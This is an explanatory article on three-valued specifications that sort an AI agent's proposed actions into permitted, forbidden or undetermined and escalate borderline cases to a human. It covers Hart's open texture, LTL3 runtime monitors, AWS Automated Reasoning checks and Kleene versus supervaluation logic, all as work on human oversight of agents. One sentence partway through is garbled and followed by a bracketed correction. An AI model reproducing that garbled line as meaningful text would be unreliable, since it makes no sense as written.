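# Three-valued specifications that leave borderline cases to human judgment

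## What is a three-valued specification, and what problem does it address?

A three-valued specification is a formal requirement, precise enough for a computer to apply, that returns one of three verdicts for each case: permitted, forbidden or undetermined. It suits rules containing a word such as "harmful", "adequate" or "material", whose application is clear in some cases and doubtful in others. Software decides the clear cases, and a person decides the doubtful ones before the system acts. The idea comes as much from legal theory and the philosophy of language as from computer science. It has become useful in practice because of AI agents, which are programs that send messages or move money with little supervision.

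*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026), a paper on software that checks an agent's actions against regulations, gives the example of a rule that a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A conflict of interest arises when, for example, an adviser owns shares in a company she recommends to clients. The rule contains two conditions, or predicates. Checking whether the firm met the deadline only requires arithmetic on two dates, but deciding whether the conflict was material requires judgment.

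Rhodes names two errors. Over-claiming is treating a question of judgment as mechanically checkable. For example, a line of code searches for any mention of a conflict and finds one, and the firm then certifies compliance that nobody assessed. Under-claiming is treating a mechanically checkable question as a matter of judgment, such as paying for a call to a language model to compare two dates. Under-claiming wastes money, while over-claiming lets violations through unnoticed and repeats them in every copy of the agent.

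So why not find a better line of code for "material"? The trouble is partly with the word.

### Vagueness, open texture and the penumbra

A word is vague when it clearly applies to some things, clearly doesn't apply to others, and has a range of cases in between with no obvious cutoff. "Tall" is an example. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, point out that speakers who need a boundary can agree on one, and suggest 1.835 metres for a tall man.

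Open texture is harder to remedy than vagueness. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term in 1945 for the possibility that cases will arise which a concept's definition and past use do not settle. One of his examples was gold. Its spectrum seems to define it with complete precision, and people do not use the word loosely. But suppose someone found a substance that looked like gold, passed every chemical test for gold, and gave off a new kind of radiation. The word's definition and past use would not settle whether the substance was gold. Waismann granted that such things do not happen, but his point required only that they could. He wrote, "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot." Shapiro and Roberts explain that we know how to make a vague word more precise, but with open texture we do not know where the doubt will come from.

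"Material" is both vague and open-textured. It is vague because conflicts vary in size and no exact dollar amount separates the material ones from the rest. It is open-textured because cases can arise that its drafters did not foresee. Suppose the firm's AI agent recommends a fund whose manager is partly owned by the company that trained the agent's underlying model, and nobody at the firm holds a share. Drafters who had human advisers in mind may never have considered whether this is a material conflict, and a threshold for the size of an adviser's stake would not settle it.

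The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a similar point about rules in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), using the example of a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car or an aeroplane. Hart wrote that a general word must have "a core of settled meaning", or people could not communicate with it, but that around the core lies "a penumbra of debatable cases". Each debatable case shares some features with the standard case and lacks others. Logic cannot settle these cases, because it applies only after someone has decided whether the thing is a vehicle. Hart adopted the term "open texture" in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law* (1961).

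His cases, such as a bicycle in a park, are easier to foresee than Waismann's. Zeifert (2020) argues in *Rethinking Hart* that the difference is one of degree, running from the predictable to the wholly novel. This seems right for writing specifications. An agent at a financial firm will meet awkward share holdings every week and something like the model company's fund occasionally.

More information does not always help with such cases. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, describes someone trying to work out whether a project of their own has made "reasonable progress" under the terms of a grant. There is no opponent and nobody else to consult, and the difficulty remains, since it lies in what the phrase demands. A borderline case, in the sense needed here, is one of this kind: the concept in the rule has no settled application to it even when all the facts are known. (A case can also be undetermined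 for other reasons, such as a missing fact.)

Philosophers disagree about whether a vague word has a sharp boundary that nobody can discover or no sharp boundary at all. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, an article on the origins of the idea, criticizes Waismann for not properly separating questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. The design of a specification can probably stay neutral. If the true boundary of "material" is $11,350 but nobody can find that out, the firm is no better placed than if there were no boundary.

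### What a two-valued formula does with "material"

A programmer who wants a yes or no for every conflict has to write something in place of the word. Suppose she writes that a conflict is material exactly when the adviser's stake is $10,000 or more. (Every dollar figure attached to the disclosure rule, this one included, is invented for illustration.)

Her formula now returns an answer for every case. It requires no disclosure from an adviser who holds $9,900 in a tiny company and recommends it to a retired client, but it does require disclosure from an adviser who holds $10,100 in an index fund that millions of people own. A compliance officer might well dispute both results. Yet the formula returns them in the same form as the result for a ten-million-dollar stake, and nothing in the output shows that they reflect the programmer's choice.

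Hart described this move in judges. The judge thinks of an ordinary car and treats some of its features (it runs on land, carries a person and propels itself) as the definition of "vehicle" in every context. The definition then includes an electric toy car and excludes bicycles, regardless of the park rule's purpose. *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* describes the drawback of such certainty as "blindly prejudging" future cases, and traces it to two human limits. Rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts. They also have not settled what they want in those they did not foresee. For example, nobody has had to choose between quiet in the park and the children who enjoy the toy car until one turns up.

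Thresholds are still useful because people can apply them without asking anyone and can predict the result. Hart thought every legal system strikes some compromise between rules that people can safely apply by themselves and questions left for an official to settle later. A regulator with the power to amend the disclosure rule could adopt a $10,000 threshold, and people could then determine whether a conflict is material by comparing its value with that number. The programmer can't amend the rule. She can prove that the agent discloses every conflict of $10,000 or more, but this proves that the agent follows the rule only if "material" means what she wrote, which is in doubt. Choosing a different number does not help, since any single number would still classify every disputed case as either material or not material.

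### The third verdict

The alternative is to write down two conditions instead of one. The first picks out a set P of clearly permitted cases and the second a set F of clearly forbidden ones. The two sets must be disjoint: no case may belong to both. For any case x, the specification S then returns

- S(x) = permitted, if x is in P;
- S(x) = forbidden, if x is in F;
- S(x) = undetermined, if x is in neither.

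An ordinary two-valued specification is the special case in which P and F together cover every case. A three-valued specification leaves some cases outside both, and nobody has to describe them. This is useful because unexpected cases should fall into that remainder.

Suppose the disclosure rule is applied only to conflicts that consist of an adviser's ordinary shareholding. Closing a conflict file without sending a disclosure is forbidden if the stake is $50,000 or more, which is clearly material, and permitted if it is $500 or less, which is clearly not. For stakes between those amounts, closing the file without a disclosure is undetermined. Disclosing on time is permitted whatever the stake.

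| Adviser's stake (illustrative) | Closing without disclosure, two-valued formula at $10,000 | Closing without disclosure, three-valued specification |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | permitted | permitted |
| $9,900 | permitted | undetermined |
| $10,100 | forbidden | undetermined |
| $60,000 | forbidden | forbidden |

Without the restriction to ordinary shareholdings, the fund partly owned by the model company would count as clearly permitted, because the adviser's stake there is zero, which is less than $500. A novel case falls into the remainder only if the conditions for P and F are narrow enough to exclude it. Even with a third verdict, the wording of the first two can therefore reintroduce open texture.

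According to Schauer's account in the *NYU Law Review*, the legal theorist Lon Fuller took Hart to be claiming that the ordinary meaning of a rule's individual words determines its core. Fuller objected that interpretation should follow the rule's purpose. If he was right, a list of clear cases compiled word by word will contain mistakes. A tank is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, but a tank that stands in the park as a war memorial may not threaten anything the rule protects. Likewise, a $400 holding might be worrying if it consists of options that pay out only when clients follow the adviser's recommendation.

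This seems to me-sized doubts aside a reason to write the clear sets with the purpose in view, and to keep them small.

[Correction: the sentence just above is garbled. It should read: "The objection is a reason to write the clear sets with the rule's purpose in view, and to keep them small."]

The three-way division does not depend on Hart's view of word meaning, so objections to that view are not a reason to give it up. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026), a proposal for formally verified legal software, describes how the logician John Horty derives a similar division from past decisions alone. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a prohibited vehicle because its dangerous speed outweighs its recreational use. A later court must also prohibit a motorised scooter that is dangerously fast, but it must not prohibit a child's tricycle, which is not. An ambulance raises a consideration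 no court has weighed, so the court may decide either way.

### The parts of a working scheme

A specification only returns verdicts, so it needs three further parts to govern an agent. A router determines whether a case is settled automatically or goes to an adjudicator, the person or group who rules on it. A gate holds the agent's action until there is an answer. Escalation means sending an undetermined case to the adjudicator before the agent acts.

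The gate is an established idea. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) describes an architecture in which a planning component suggests actions and a separate reasoner checks them against a formal theory of the relevant norms before they are carried out.

For example, the firm's agent records that an adviser who recommends a packaging company owns $12,000 of its shares. The agent proposes to close the file without a disclosure. The amount is more than $500 but less than $50,000, so the verdict is undetermined. The gate holds the closure, and the router sends the file to a compliance officer. She considers the size of the company, the adviser's finances and what the client was told, and rules that the conflict is material, so the agent sends the disclosure. If she had ruled that it was not material, the gate would have let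 the agent close the file without a disclosure.

Linna and Linna (2025) note in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that a judge has to rule and may not answer *non liquet*, "it is not clear". A three-valued specification may give that answer only because someone else in the scheme must decide the case.

The deadline keeps running while the closure is on hold. If the three days start on Tuesday, the disclosure is due by Thursday. A gate can block forbidden acts, but it can't stop a firm from breaking a disclosure rule by doing nothing. If the officer has not replied by Thursday, the sensible fallback is therefore to disclose, which the rule allows for a conflict of any size.

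Rhodes observes that remedies based on escalation all depend on reliably deciding what to escalate. The router makes this decision. If it wrongly treats a case as settled, the case never reaches a person, so nobody can notice the mistake.

### The pattern in use

Developers already build permission systems with three outcomes, usually some version of allow, deny and ask. Microsoft's *Approval Workflows*, a tutorial for agent developers, includes a sample policy that always lets an agent search documents and never lets it delete a database. A request to transfer funds or send an email goes to a human reviewer and stays pending until the reviewer approves or denies it. If nobody responds within the time limit (300 seconds in the example), the system denies the request.

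The tutorial's system has the router, the gate and the adjudicator, but it is not quite a three-valued specification. Its sample policy sorts actions by tool name, so every transfer of funds goes to a person, however routine. The system also allows any action that matches no rule. In the tutorial's output, the agent gets permission to write a file because no rule covers that action. Under a three-valued specification, an unlisted case is undetermined and goes to a person for review.

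*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a proposed standard for high-risk AI actions, goes to the other extreme. Its gate allows an action only when every condition on a list holds, and otherwise denies it and records a reason. This is safer than allowing actions nobody anticipated, but a denial can mean either that the action breaks a rule or merely that it did not meet the conditions for permission, and the case of the adviser with $12,000 depends on which it is.

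The value of a three-valued scheme depends on how much of the agent's behaviour it can certify without a human ruling and how much human attention the rest takes. Hart's *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* gives some reason to worry about both. It discusses a law that requires an industry to charge a "fair rate", and grants that some extreme rates are plainly fair or unfair from the outset, but adds that they are unlikely to occur in practice. If advisers' stakes mostly fall between $500 and $50,000, the specification will classify the clear cases correctly, but few will arise. The compliance officer will get nearly every file, and people who approve requests all day may stop reading them. The firm could narrow the borderline range by moving the two figures closer together, but each step would settle in advance some cases that the rule left open, which was the problem with the $10,000 formula.

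## What can make a case undetermined?

A specification can leave a case open for at least five reasons, and only one is that it is unsettled whether the word "material" applies. Many of the files on the compliance officer's desk may therefore not need her judgment. The table shows how each reason could arise at the firm.

| Source | Example under the disclosure rule (invented) | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
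| Borderline concept | The adviser owns $12,000 of shares in the company she recommends, and the file is complete | A person rules |
| Missing fact | The file does not record how many shares she owns | Someone finds out |
| Unfinished run | It is the second business day and the agent has not yet sent the disclosure | The system waits |
| Ambiguous translation | The three days could start when she bought the shares or when she recommended them | The rule's author clarifies |
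| Proof not found | A checker tries to prove that the agent can never miss a deadline, and reaches its time limit | The firm computes for longer or restricts the agent |

Only the borderline concept requires a normative judgment, which here means deciding what the firm should treat as material. The other four can be resolved by consulting a share register, a clock, the rule's author or an engineer.

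Suppose the firm puts all five kinds of case into one queue marked "undetermined". The officer is asked to decide whether the conflict is material in the file with no share count. She may guess at a typical holding and rule on that, and the records will then show a human judgment where the firm only lacked a number. If the router makes the opposite mistake and treats the $12,000 stake as a case of missing information, an assistant will waste effort collecting more documents, and the officer will still have to decide.

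### Borderline and unknown

We learn more about a case from being told that it is borderline than from being told that its status is unknown. *Exploiting Vagueness for Multi-Agent Consensus* (Crosscombe and Lawry, 2016) illustrates this with the statement "Ethel is short". Suppose everyone below some lower height is definitely short and everyone above some upper height is definitely not. If we learn that Ethel is borderline short, we know that her height lies between the two limits, whereas learning that nobody knows whether she is short tells us nothing about her height.

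Likewise, if the adviser's ordinary shareholding is borderline, the officer knows the stake is between $500 and $50,000, but if its status is merely unknown, the stake could be $50 or $5 million, and either figure would settle the case without a ruling. So it makes sense to look for missing facts before asking for one.

Crosscombe and Lawry restrict their middle value to statements that can have borderline cases. "Ethel is strictly less than 1.4 metres tall" cannot have them, even if we don't know whether it is true. The deadline in the disclosure rule is similar. A router that records which predicates can have borderline cases would never send the officer a case just to decide whether one date comes before another.

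The point about Ethel depends on having two limits on a single scale, so it fits vagueness better than open texture. The fund partly owned by the company behind the agent's model is undetermined because nobody listed a case like it, and knowing this does not place the conflict within any range of sizes. An escalated file should say why the specification left the case open, because a case between two figures and a case unlike anything on the list require different kinds of thought.

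### Runs that have not finished

Some cases are undetermined only because events are still under way. This happens in runtime verification, where a program called a monitor checks a running system's behaviour against a formula. The formula is often written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes sequences of events with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite run, but a monitor can check only the finite part that has happened so far.

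Earlier researchers had tried to give that finite part a yes or a no. On a weak view the formula holds as long as nothing has gone wrong, and on a strong view it holds only once the events so far have established it. In 2006 Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Monitoring of real-time properties*, argued that both views mislead in some cases and proposed a third value. Their logic, LTL3, keeps the formulas of LTL. For a finite run u and a formula φ, the verdict is

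- true, if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ;
- false, if no infinite continuation of u satisfies φ;
- inconclusive, otherwise.

Take the rule "no payment before approval". In LTL this becomes ¬pay U approve, where ¬ means "not" and U means "until". While the agent has neither paid nor received approval, the verdict is inconclusive, because either event could come next. If it pays first, the verdict becomes false and stays false, since no later approval can undo the payment. If approval comes first, the verdict becomes true and stays true however many payments follow. (Under this formula, a payment in the same step as the approval complies.)

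No human judgment is needed while this verdict is inconclusive, because the gate can test each proposed action by adding it to the run so far and checking the monitor's verdict. Adding a payment before approval makes the verdict false, so the gate blocks it. Opening a document leaves the verdict inconclusive, so the gate allows it. If the firm escalated every inconclusive verdict, the officer would have to review each document the agent opened before approval.

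Some cases stay undetermined however long the monitor waits. The rule "every request is eventually answered" is written G(request → F answer), where G means "always" and F means "eventually". Suppose the agent has received three requests and answered two. The verdict is inconclusive because the agent might answer the third and every later request, which would satisfy the formula, or it might never answer the third, which would violate it. If it does answer the third, the verdict is still inconclusive, because a fourth request could arrive and never be answered. The same reasoning applies to any finite run, so the monitor can never return true or false for this rule.

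In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011) call a finite run "ugly" if no further events could lead to a verdict. A formula is monitorable if no finite run is ugly for it. Formulas that fail this test are common in practice. The researchers built monitors for 97 formulas from a published collection of real specifications, and 43 of the monitors (44 elsewhere in the paper) could only return "inconclusive".

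In *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart use four values, splitting the inconclusive verdict into "possibly true" and "possibly false" depending on how the formula would come out if the run stopped now. The verdict is possibly false while the third request is outstanding and becomes possibly true once the agent answers. Neither verdict is final, but the distinction would help someone who watches a queue of requests.

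To get a final verdict, someone has to change the rule, most obviously by adding a deadline. "Every request is answered within two days" can fail at a definite moment. But the original rule had no two-day limit, so whoever picks that number is deciding what the rule should require, much as the programmer did with her $10,000. The disclosure rule already has a deadline, so a clearly material conflict gets a verdict by the end of the third business day. The rule as a whole can be broken but never finally satisfied, because another conflict can always arise. For rules with deadlines, Bauer and colleagues also gave a timed version of their logic that can express how soon an event must follow.

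### Ambiguous translations and missing proofs

Before a computer can check a rule written in English, a person or a language model has to translate it into logic. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which presents a system for translating English into temporal logic, reviewed the field's benchmark datasets, found ambiguities and several inconsistencies, and removed 48.43% of the data. That figure gives some idea of how often the English is at fault.

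"No payment before approval" is ambiguous. The formula given above requires approval to come at some point, so a firm that never pays and never gets approval violates it. Many English speakers would think that firm had kept the rule. A second formula could accept the infinite run in which neither event happens, but both formulas would still give the same LTL3 verdict on every finite run. The monitor therefore behaves identically under both readings, and nobody needs to choose between them. An ambiguity is worth resolving only if the readings lead to different verdicts in cases that can come up.

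The ambiguity about when the three days start does matter, and automatic checks on the translation may not catch it. *FOL-Proof* (2026), a method for verifying translations into logic, certifies a formula if it is logically equivalent to at least one of the sentence's admissible readings. This filters out formulas that nobody could have meant. But if the rule can be read either way, a formula that counts the three days from the purchase and one that counts them from the recommendation could both pass.

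Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, use a different test on Texas statutes about transportation and about parks and wildlife. A model translates a sentence into logic, back into English, and into logic again, and a formal tool compares the two formulas. If they differ, the comparison helps locate the faulty step. A match is evidence that the translation is faithful, although the model could give the sentence the same unintended reading both times.

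The remedy for ambiguity is to ask the author, who can say which reading was intended if they had one in mind. If the drafters of the disclosure rule never considered when the three days start, a "clarification" is a new decision and needs someone with the authority to make it. A request for clarification should therefore be able to turn into an escalation.

A case can also be undetermined because a checker has not found a proof, even though the question may have a definite answer. Suppose the firm wants to know before deployment whether the agent could ever miss a deadline. A monitor follows one run as it happens, but this question covers every possible run. Bauer and colleagues note that the number of states a checker has to search often becomes infeasibly large. If the checker reaches its time limit, the compliance officer can only guess at the answer, but the firm can give the checker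 longer or simplify the agent, for example by having it work on one file at a time. Some questions stay open however long a checker runs.

*FOL-Proof* usefully distinguishes a search that finished from one that merely stopped. NotDerivable means that an exhaustive search of the supported possibilities found no matching reading, and Abstain means that the check was inconclusive. An LTL3 monitor doesn't need this distinction, because Bauer and colleagues proved that their construction returns the correct one of the three values for every finite run. When it returns "inconclusive", the run can still be extended to satisfy the property or to violate it.

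Some other monitors lack this property and report a violation only when the events so far display it in a way that matches the formula's wording. Bauer and colleagues give a contrived example, "always, either p or eventually something impossible", which is logically equivalent to "always p". Once p fails, every continuation violates the formula, but none displays the violation in the form these monitors can detect. Waiting for more events would not help, even though the run looks unfinished from outside, because the missing piece is a step of inference.

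### A deployed system: Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a tool called Automated Reasoning checks, part of its Bedrock platform, that distinguishes several of these sources. It compares a chatbot's answers with an organization's written policy. Language models first turn the policy into variables and logical rules, which people can inspect and correct.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes how each answer is checked in two steps. First, several language models independently translate the question and answer into premises and claims, using the policy's variables. Then an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once, tests the claims against the policy's rules. AWS calls the solver's step mathematically sound but warns that the translation may contain errors.

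In AWS's example, a rule makes full-time employees with more than 12 months' service eligible for parental leave. An employee says she works full-time and has been there for 18 months, and the chatbot tells her she is eligible. The models set "full-time" to true and the length of service to 18, and treat her eligibility as the claim. The claim follows from the rule and these values, so the result is VALID.

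The models may disagree about the translation. The service gives each translation a confidence score based on the share of models that support it, and the customer sets the minimum score. Raising that minimum from, say, 0.5 to 0.9 sends more inputs back as ambiguous but lowers the risk of accepting a wrong translation. An, Bayless and colleagues, who developed the system, report in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* that all three models must agree by default.

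The service has seven result types:

| Result | When the service returns it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | The rules and premises imply the claim | None: settled |
| INVALID | The rules and premises imply that the claim is false | None: settled |
| SATISFIABLE | The claim could be true or false, given the rules and premises | Missing fact |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises contradict the rules, or either contains a contradiction | Usually a faulty translation |
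| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | Too few models agree on a translation | Ambiguous translation |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | Some or all of the text does not fit the policy's variables | Failed translation |
| TOO_COMPLEX | The input exceeds the service's processing limits | Proof not found |

The assignments to sources are approximate, but SATISFIABLE usually indicates a missing fact. An and colleagues describe a visitor over 65 who has $35.40 to spend on a park ticket in the low season. A chatbot tells her that this is not enough. The ordinary senior price comes to $35.75, but she could get in for just under $35.34 by buying credits. The solver returns SATISFIABLE with two scenarios, one in which she buys credits and one in which she does not. Two of Anthropic's Claude models judged the chatbot's answer valid.

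A SATISFIABLE result can also come from a mistranslation. In logic, the parental leave rule makes one group of employees eligible and leaves everyone else's eligibility undetermined. If the chatbot told someone with three months' service that she was eligible, that rule alone could not refute the claim, so the result would be SATISFIABLE. Gathering more facts about her would not help. The policy's author probably meant that only employees with more than 12 months' service are eligible, and the translation left out the "only".

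IMPOSSIBLE often has a similar cause. In an airline policy that An and colleagues studied, an early clause refuses refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, and a later passage lists exceptions. The automatic translation did not connect the two, so its rules both granted and refused a refund to a passenger whom the airline had denied boarding. The contradiction can also come from the user, as when someone claims to work both full-time and part-time. The remedy then is to correct the facts.

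A VALID result also needs care, because it covers only the parts of the text that the models translated. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The service might return VALID if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. It will probably list the fake note as an untranslated premise, but a customer who looks only at the verdict will miss it. AWS advises customers to treat such items as a warning.

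The overall verdict can also hide a clear policy violation. When an answer contains several claims, the service reports only the worst result, and it ranks TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS as worse than INVALID. An answer with one ambiguous claim and one that plainly breaks the policy is therefore reported as ambiguous. A customer who reads only the overall verdict might ask for clarification of an answer that is already wrong.

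Two of the five sources have no result type. An unfinished run has none because the service checks an answer at a single moment. The lack of one for borderline concepts matters more. Suppose the firm's policy has a yes-or-no variable for "the conflict is material" and requires disclosure exactly when it is true. The agent writes that the adviser owns $12,000 of shares and that no disclosure is necessary. What happens next depends on the translators:

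- If they leave the variable blank, the result is SATISFIABLE, and AWS's advice is to find or ask for the missing condition.
- If they disagree about it, the result is TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS, and the advice is to improve the variable's description or ask the user for clarification.
- If they all set it to "not material", the result is VALID, and the advice is to give the answer to the user.

None of this advice sends the case to someone who can rule on it. Improving the description may do the most harm. If an engineer adds "set to true for stakes of $10,000 or more", the models will probably agree from then on, and the firm will be back with the two-valued formula. AWS's own definitions make this mistake easier. AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningFinding*, a technical reference page, defines the ambiguous result as text with several valid logical interpretations, but what the service measures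 is disagreement between models. They may disagree because one of them made an error, or because the concept is borderline. (Whether model agreement can show that a question is mechanically checkable is a separate problem.)

Replacing the solver with something more flexible would not supply the missing result. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, argue that solver encodings cannot express some structures common in real policies, such as repeating a check over parts of a text chosen while the policy is being applied. Their system turns a policy into code that uses small language models to answer narrow questions. It can handle more policies this way, but each question has a fixed set of answers, typically two, so "Is this conflict material?" would normally get a yes or a no.

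### Measured performance

Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) reported in the first version of the developers' paper that the method exceeds 99% soundness. The later version, by An and colleagues, uses soundness to mean the share of all decisions that are not false approvals. They tested 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents three times each, for 1,689 decisions. With all three models required to agree, the service returned VALID for 10 answers that were not valid, so soundness was 99.4%.

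The service returned VALID only 179 times, and 10 of those verdicts were wrong, so about one approval in eighteen was mistaken. Soundness does not measure that rate, and a checker that never approved anything would have a soundness of 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention, so they also report recall, the share of valid answers that the service recognized, which was 14.9%. Using one translation instead of three raised recall to 28.0% and lowered soundness to 98.4%. The strict setting avoids false approvals fairly well but leaves most valid answers unapproved.

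Those figures come from automatically translated policies that nobody had corrected. On the airline's policy, several person-hours of correction raised recall from 25% to 45.5% and soundness from 96.8% to 100%. The test was small, with 62 items, and the people making the corrections had used some of them along the way. Much of their work was finding ambiguities in the airline's own text. For instance, the policy offered a possible refund for a delay of five hours or more but didn't make clear whether passengers who travelled anyway could claim it.

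An and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that the sources need different remedies. They gave a language model the service's feedback on rejected answers and let it revise each answer up to five times. The share that became VALID depended heavily on the original result:

| Original result | Share that became VALID |
|---|---|
| INVALID | 83.3% |
| SATISFIABLE | 68.8% |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | 40.0% |
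| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | 24.6% |
| IMPOSSIBLE | 0% |

Rewriting the answer usually worked when the answer was wrong or left out a condition. It worked much less well when the problem was in the translation, where the developers found it more effective to revise the policy's variables. When the result is SATISFIABLE, a chatbot can repair its answer by adding "if you have worked here for more than a year", but an agent about to approve the leave has to find out whether the employee has worked there that long.

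AWS advises customers not to design policies in which the translation step has to interpret a value, and following this advice would help with "material". The firm could let only the three-valued specification set the materiality variable in clear cases, and only the officer's ruling set it in borderline ones. The text sent to the service would then contain the ruling, and the models would only have to copy it. If the variable is blank although the file is complete, the firm knows that the case is waiting for the officer.

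## How do borderline parts combine into a verdict on a whole rule?

The compliance officer rules on whether a conflict is material, but the firm needs to know whether it has kept the disclosure rule. Doubt about one predicate does not always leave the verdict on the whole rule in doubt. If the agent sends the disclosure on the first day, the firm has complied whether or not the conflict was material, so the officer does not need to rule on it.

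There are two main ways to combine the parts. Kleene evaluation uses fixed tables to compute the rule's value from the values of its parts. Supervaluation checks whether the rule comes out the same under every acceptable way of drawing the line around "material". The two methods agree on most simple rules. Where they differ, Kleene evaluation sends the officer cases she does not need to judge.

### The strong Kleene tables

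The logician Stephen Kleene defined his three-valued logic in 1938. In the version that Crosscombe and Lawry use for vague statements, a true statement has the value 1, a false one 0 and a borderline one 1/2. "Not x" has the value 1 − x, "x and y" takes the smaller of the two values, and "x or y" takes the larger. "If x then y" means "not x, or y", so its value is the larger of 1 − x and y.

| x | y | x and y | x or y | if x then y |
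|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The disclosure rule is "if M then D", where M is "the conflict is material" and D is "the firm disclosed it in time". Its value is the larger of 1 − M and D. For a borderline conflict, M is 1/2, so 1 − M is also 1/2. If the firm disclosed in time, D is 1, so the rule's value is 1 and the firm satisfied the rule. If it disclosed late or not at all, D is 0, so the rule's value is 1/2 and the case is undetermined.

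Suppose the firm has 1,000 conflicts in a year and discloses 95% of each kind in time (all these figures are invented):

| Kind of conflict | Number | Disclosed in time | Rule satisfied | Rule violated | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly immaterial | 600 | 570 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Clearly material | 100 | 95 | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Borderline | 300 | 285 | 285 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 1,000 | 950 | 980 | 5 | 15 |

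Materiality is borderline in 30% of the cases, but the rule is undetermined in only 1.5%. If the gate runs the same calculation whenever the agent proposes to close a file without a disclosure, it can block the 5 violations and escalate the 15 undetermined cases before the deadline passes.

The firm can save more work by checking the dates first. In 950 cases the disclosure went out in time, so the rule's value is 1 and neither a person nor a language model has to assess materiality. Only 50 conflicts need sorting into material, immaterial and borderline.

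The 1.5% depends on how often the agent discloses and on the form of the rule. If the agent disclosed only half of the borderline conflicts in time, 150 cases would be undetermined. Under a rule to disclose a conflict exactly when it is material, all 300 borderline cases would be undetermined whatever the agent did, because disclosing an immaterial conflict would break the rule, as would staying silent about a material one.

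### Equivalent rules with different values

Suppose the firm also has an internal policy. It must disclose a material conflict to the client (A) and enter any other conflict in a register (B). Two programmers write this policy differently:

- The conditional version is "(if M then A) and (if not M then B)".
- The either-or version is "(M and A) or (not M and B)".

In two-valued logic the versions are equivalent, so a reviewer would have no reason to prefer one. When the agent handles the adviser with $12,000 of shares, a borderline conflict, it does both A and B to be safe. Both parts of the conditional version then have the value 1, so the whole does too. In the either-or version, "M and A" and "not M and B" are both 1/2, so the whole is 1/2 and the file goes to the officer.

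She has nothing useful to decide, because if the conflict is material, the agent has complied by disclosing it, and if not, by registering it. The Kleene tables don't capture this because they combine two values of 1/2 without recording that both come from the same predicate and that one part must therefore be true when the other is false.

Supervaluation keeps track of this. The philosopher Kit Fine gave the classic defence of it in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). On his account, a vague sentence is true if it is true under every admissible way of making it completely precise, false if it is false under all of them, and otherwise neither. For ordinary shareholdings at the firm, each admissible way of making "material" precise is a threshold between $500 and $50,000. The $12,000 stake is material under the lower thresholds and immaterial under the higher ones. The agent has complied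 under all of them, so supervaluation makes both versions of the policy true.

The conditional version is not better in general, as the results for a borderline conflict show:

| What the agent did | Conditional version (Kleene) | Either-or version (Kleene) | Supervaluation, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed and registered | 1 | 1/2 | True |
| Neither | 1/2 | 0 | False |
| Disclosed only | 1/2 | 1/2 | Undetermined |
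| Registered only | 1/2 | 1/2 | Undetermined |

An agent that does neither has broken the policy wherever anyone draws the line, but the conditional version gives 1/2. Such errors are always on the cautious side. When Kleene evaluation returns 1 or 0, every precise version of the policy returns the same value, so awkward wording can waste the officer's time but cannot produce a settled verdict when there is real doubt.

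### Removing the needless escalations

Circuit designers face the same problem, because a signal inside a chip can be neither a clear 0 nor a clear 1. They say a circuit has a hazard when its output is unstable even though every way of settling its inputs would give the same output. Ikenmeyer, Komarath and colleagues (2017), in *On the complexity of hazard-free circuits*, illustrate this with a multiplexer, a circuit that passes on one of two inputs depending on a third. It has the same logic as the firm's policy, with M determining whether A or B applies. *Karchmer-Wigderson Games for Hazard-free Computation* (2021) points out that different fields use different terms for the same three-valued logic, so many results carry over.

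The programmer can remove the hazards from the either-or version by adding a third option, "or (A and B)". This option is redundant in two-valued logic, since anyone who does both things already complies. In Kleene's logic, it raises the value to 1 for an agent that does both and leaves it at 0 for one that does neither.

David Huffman proved in 1957 that every two-valued function has a hazard-free circuit, so a suitable wording always exists. That wording may be enormous, because Ikenmeyer and colleagues proved that some functions with reasonably small circuits have only exponentially large hazard-free ones. The increase in size is much smaller if only a few inputs can be unstable at once. They also showed that deciding whether a given circuit has a hazard is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

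A firm can often avoid the problem without any of this. Ikenmeyer and colleagues prove that a circuit built only from "and" and "or" never has a hazard. The same holds for a rule in which each predicate is always plain or always negated, because a programmer could replace "not material" throughout with a new predicate, "immaterial". The rule "if M then D" means "not M, or D", so M appears only negated and D only plain. Supervaluation would therefore not remove any of the 15 undetermined cases in the count. The policy about the register uses M both plain and negated, and rules like that are worth checking for hazards.

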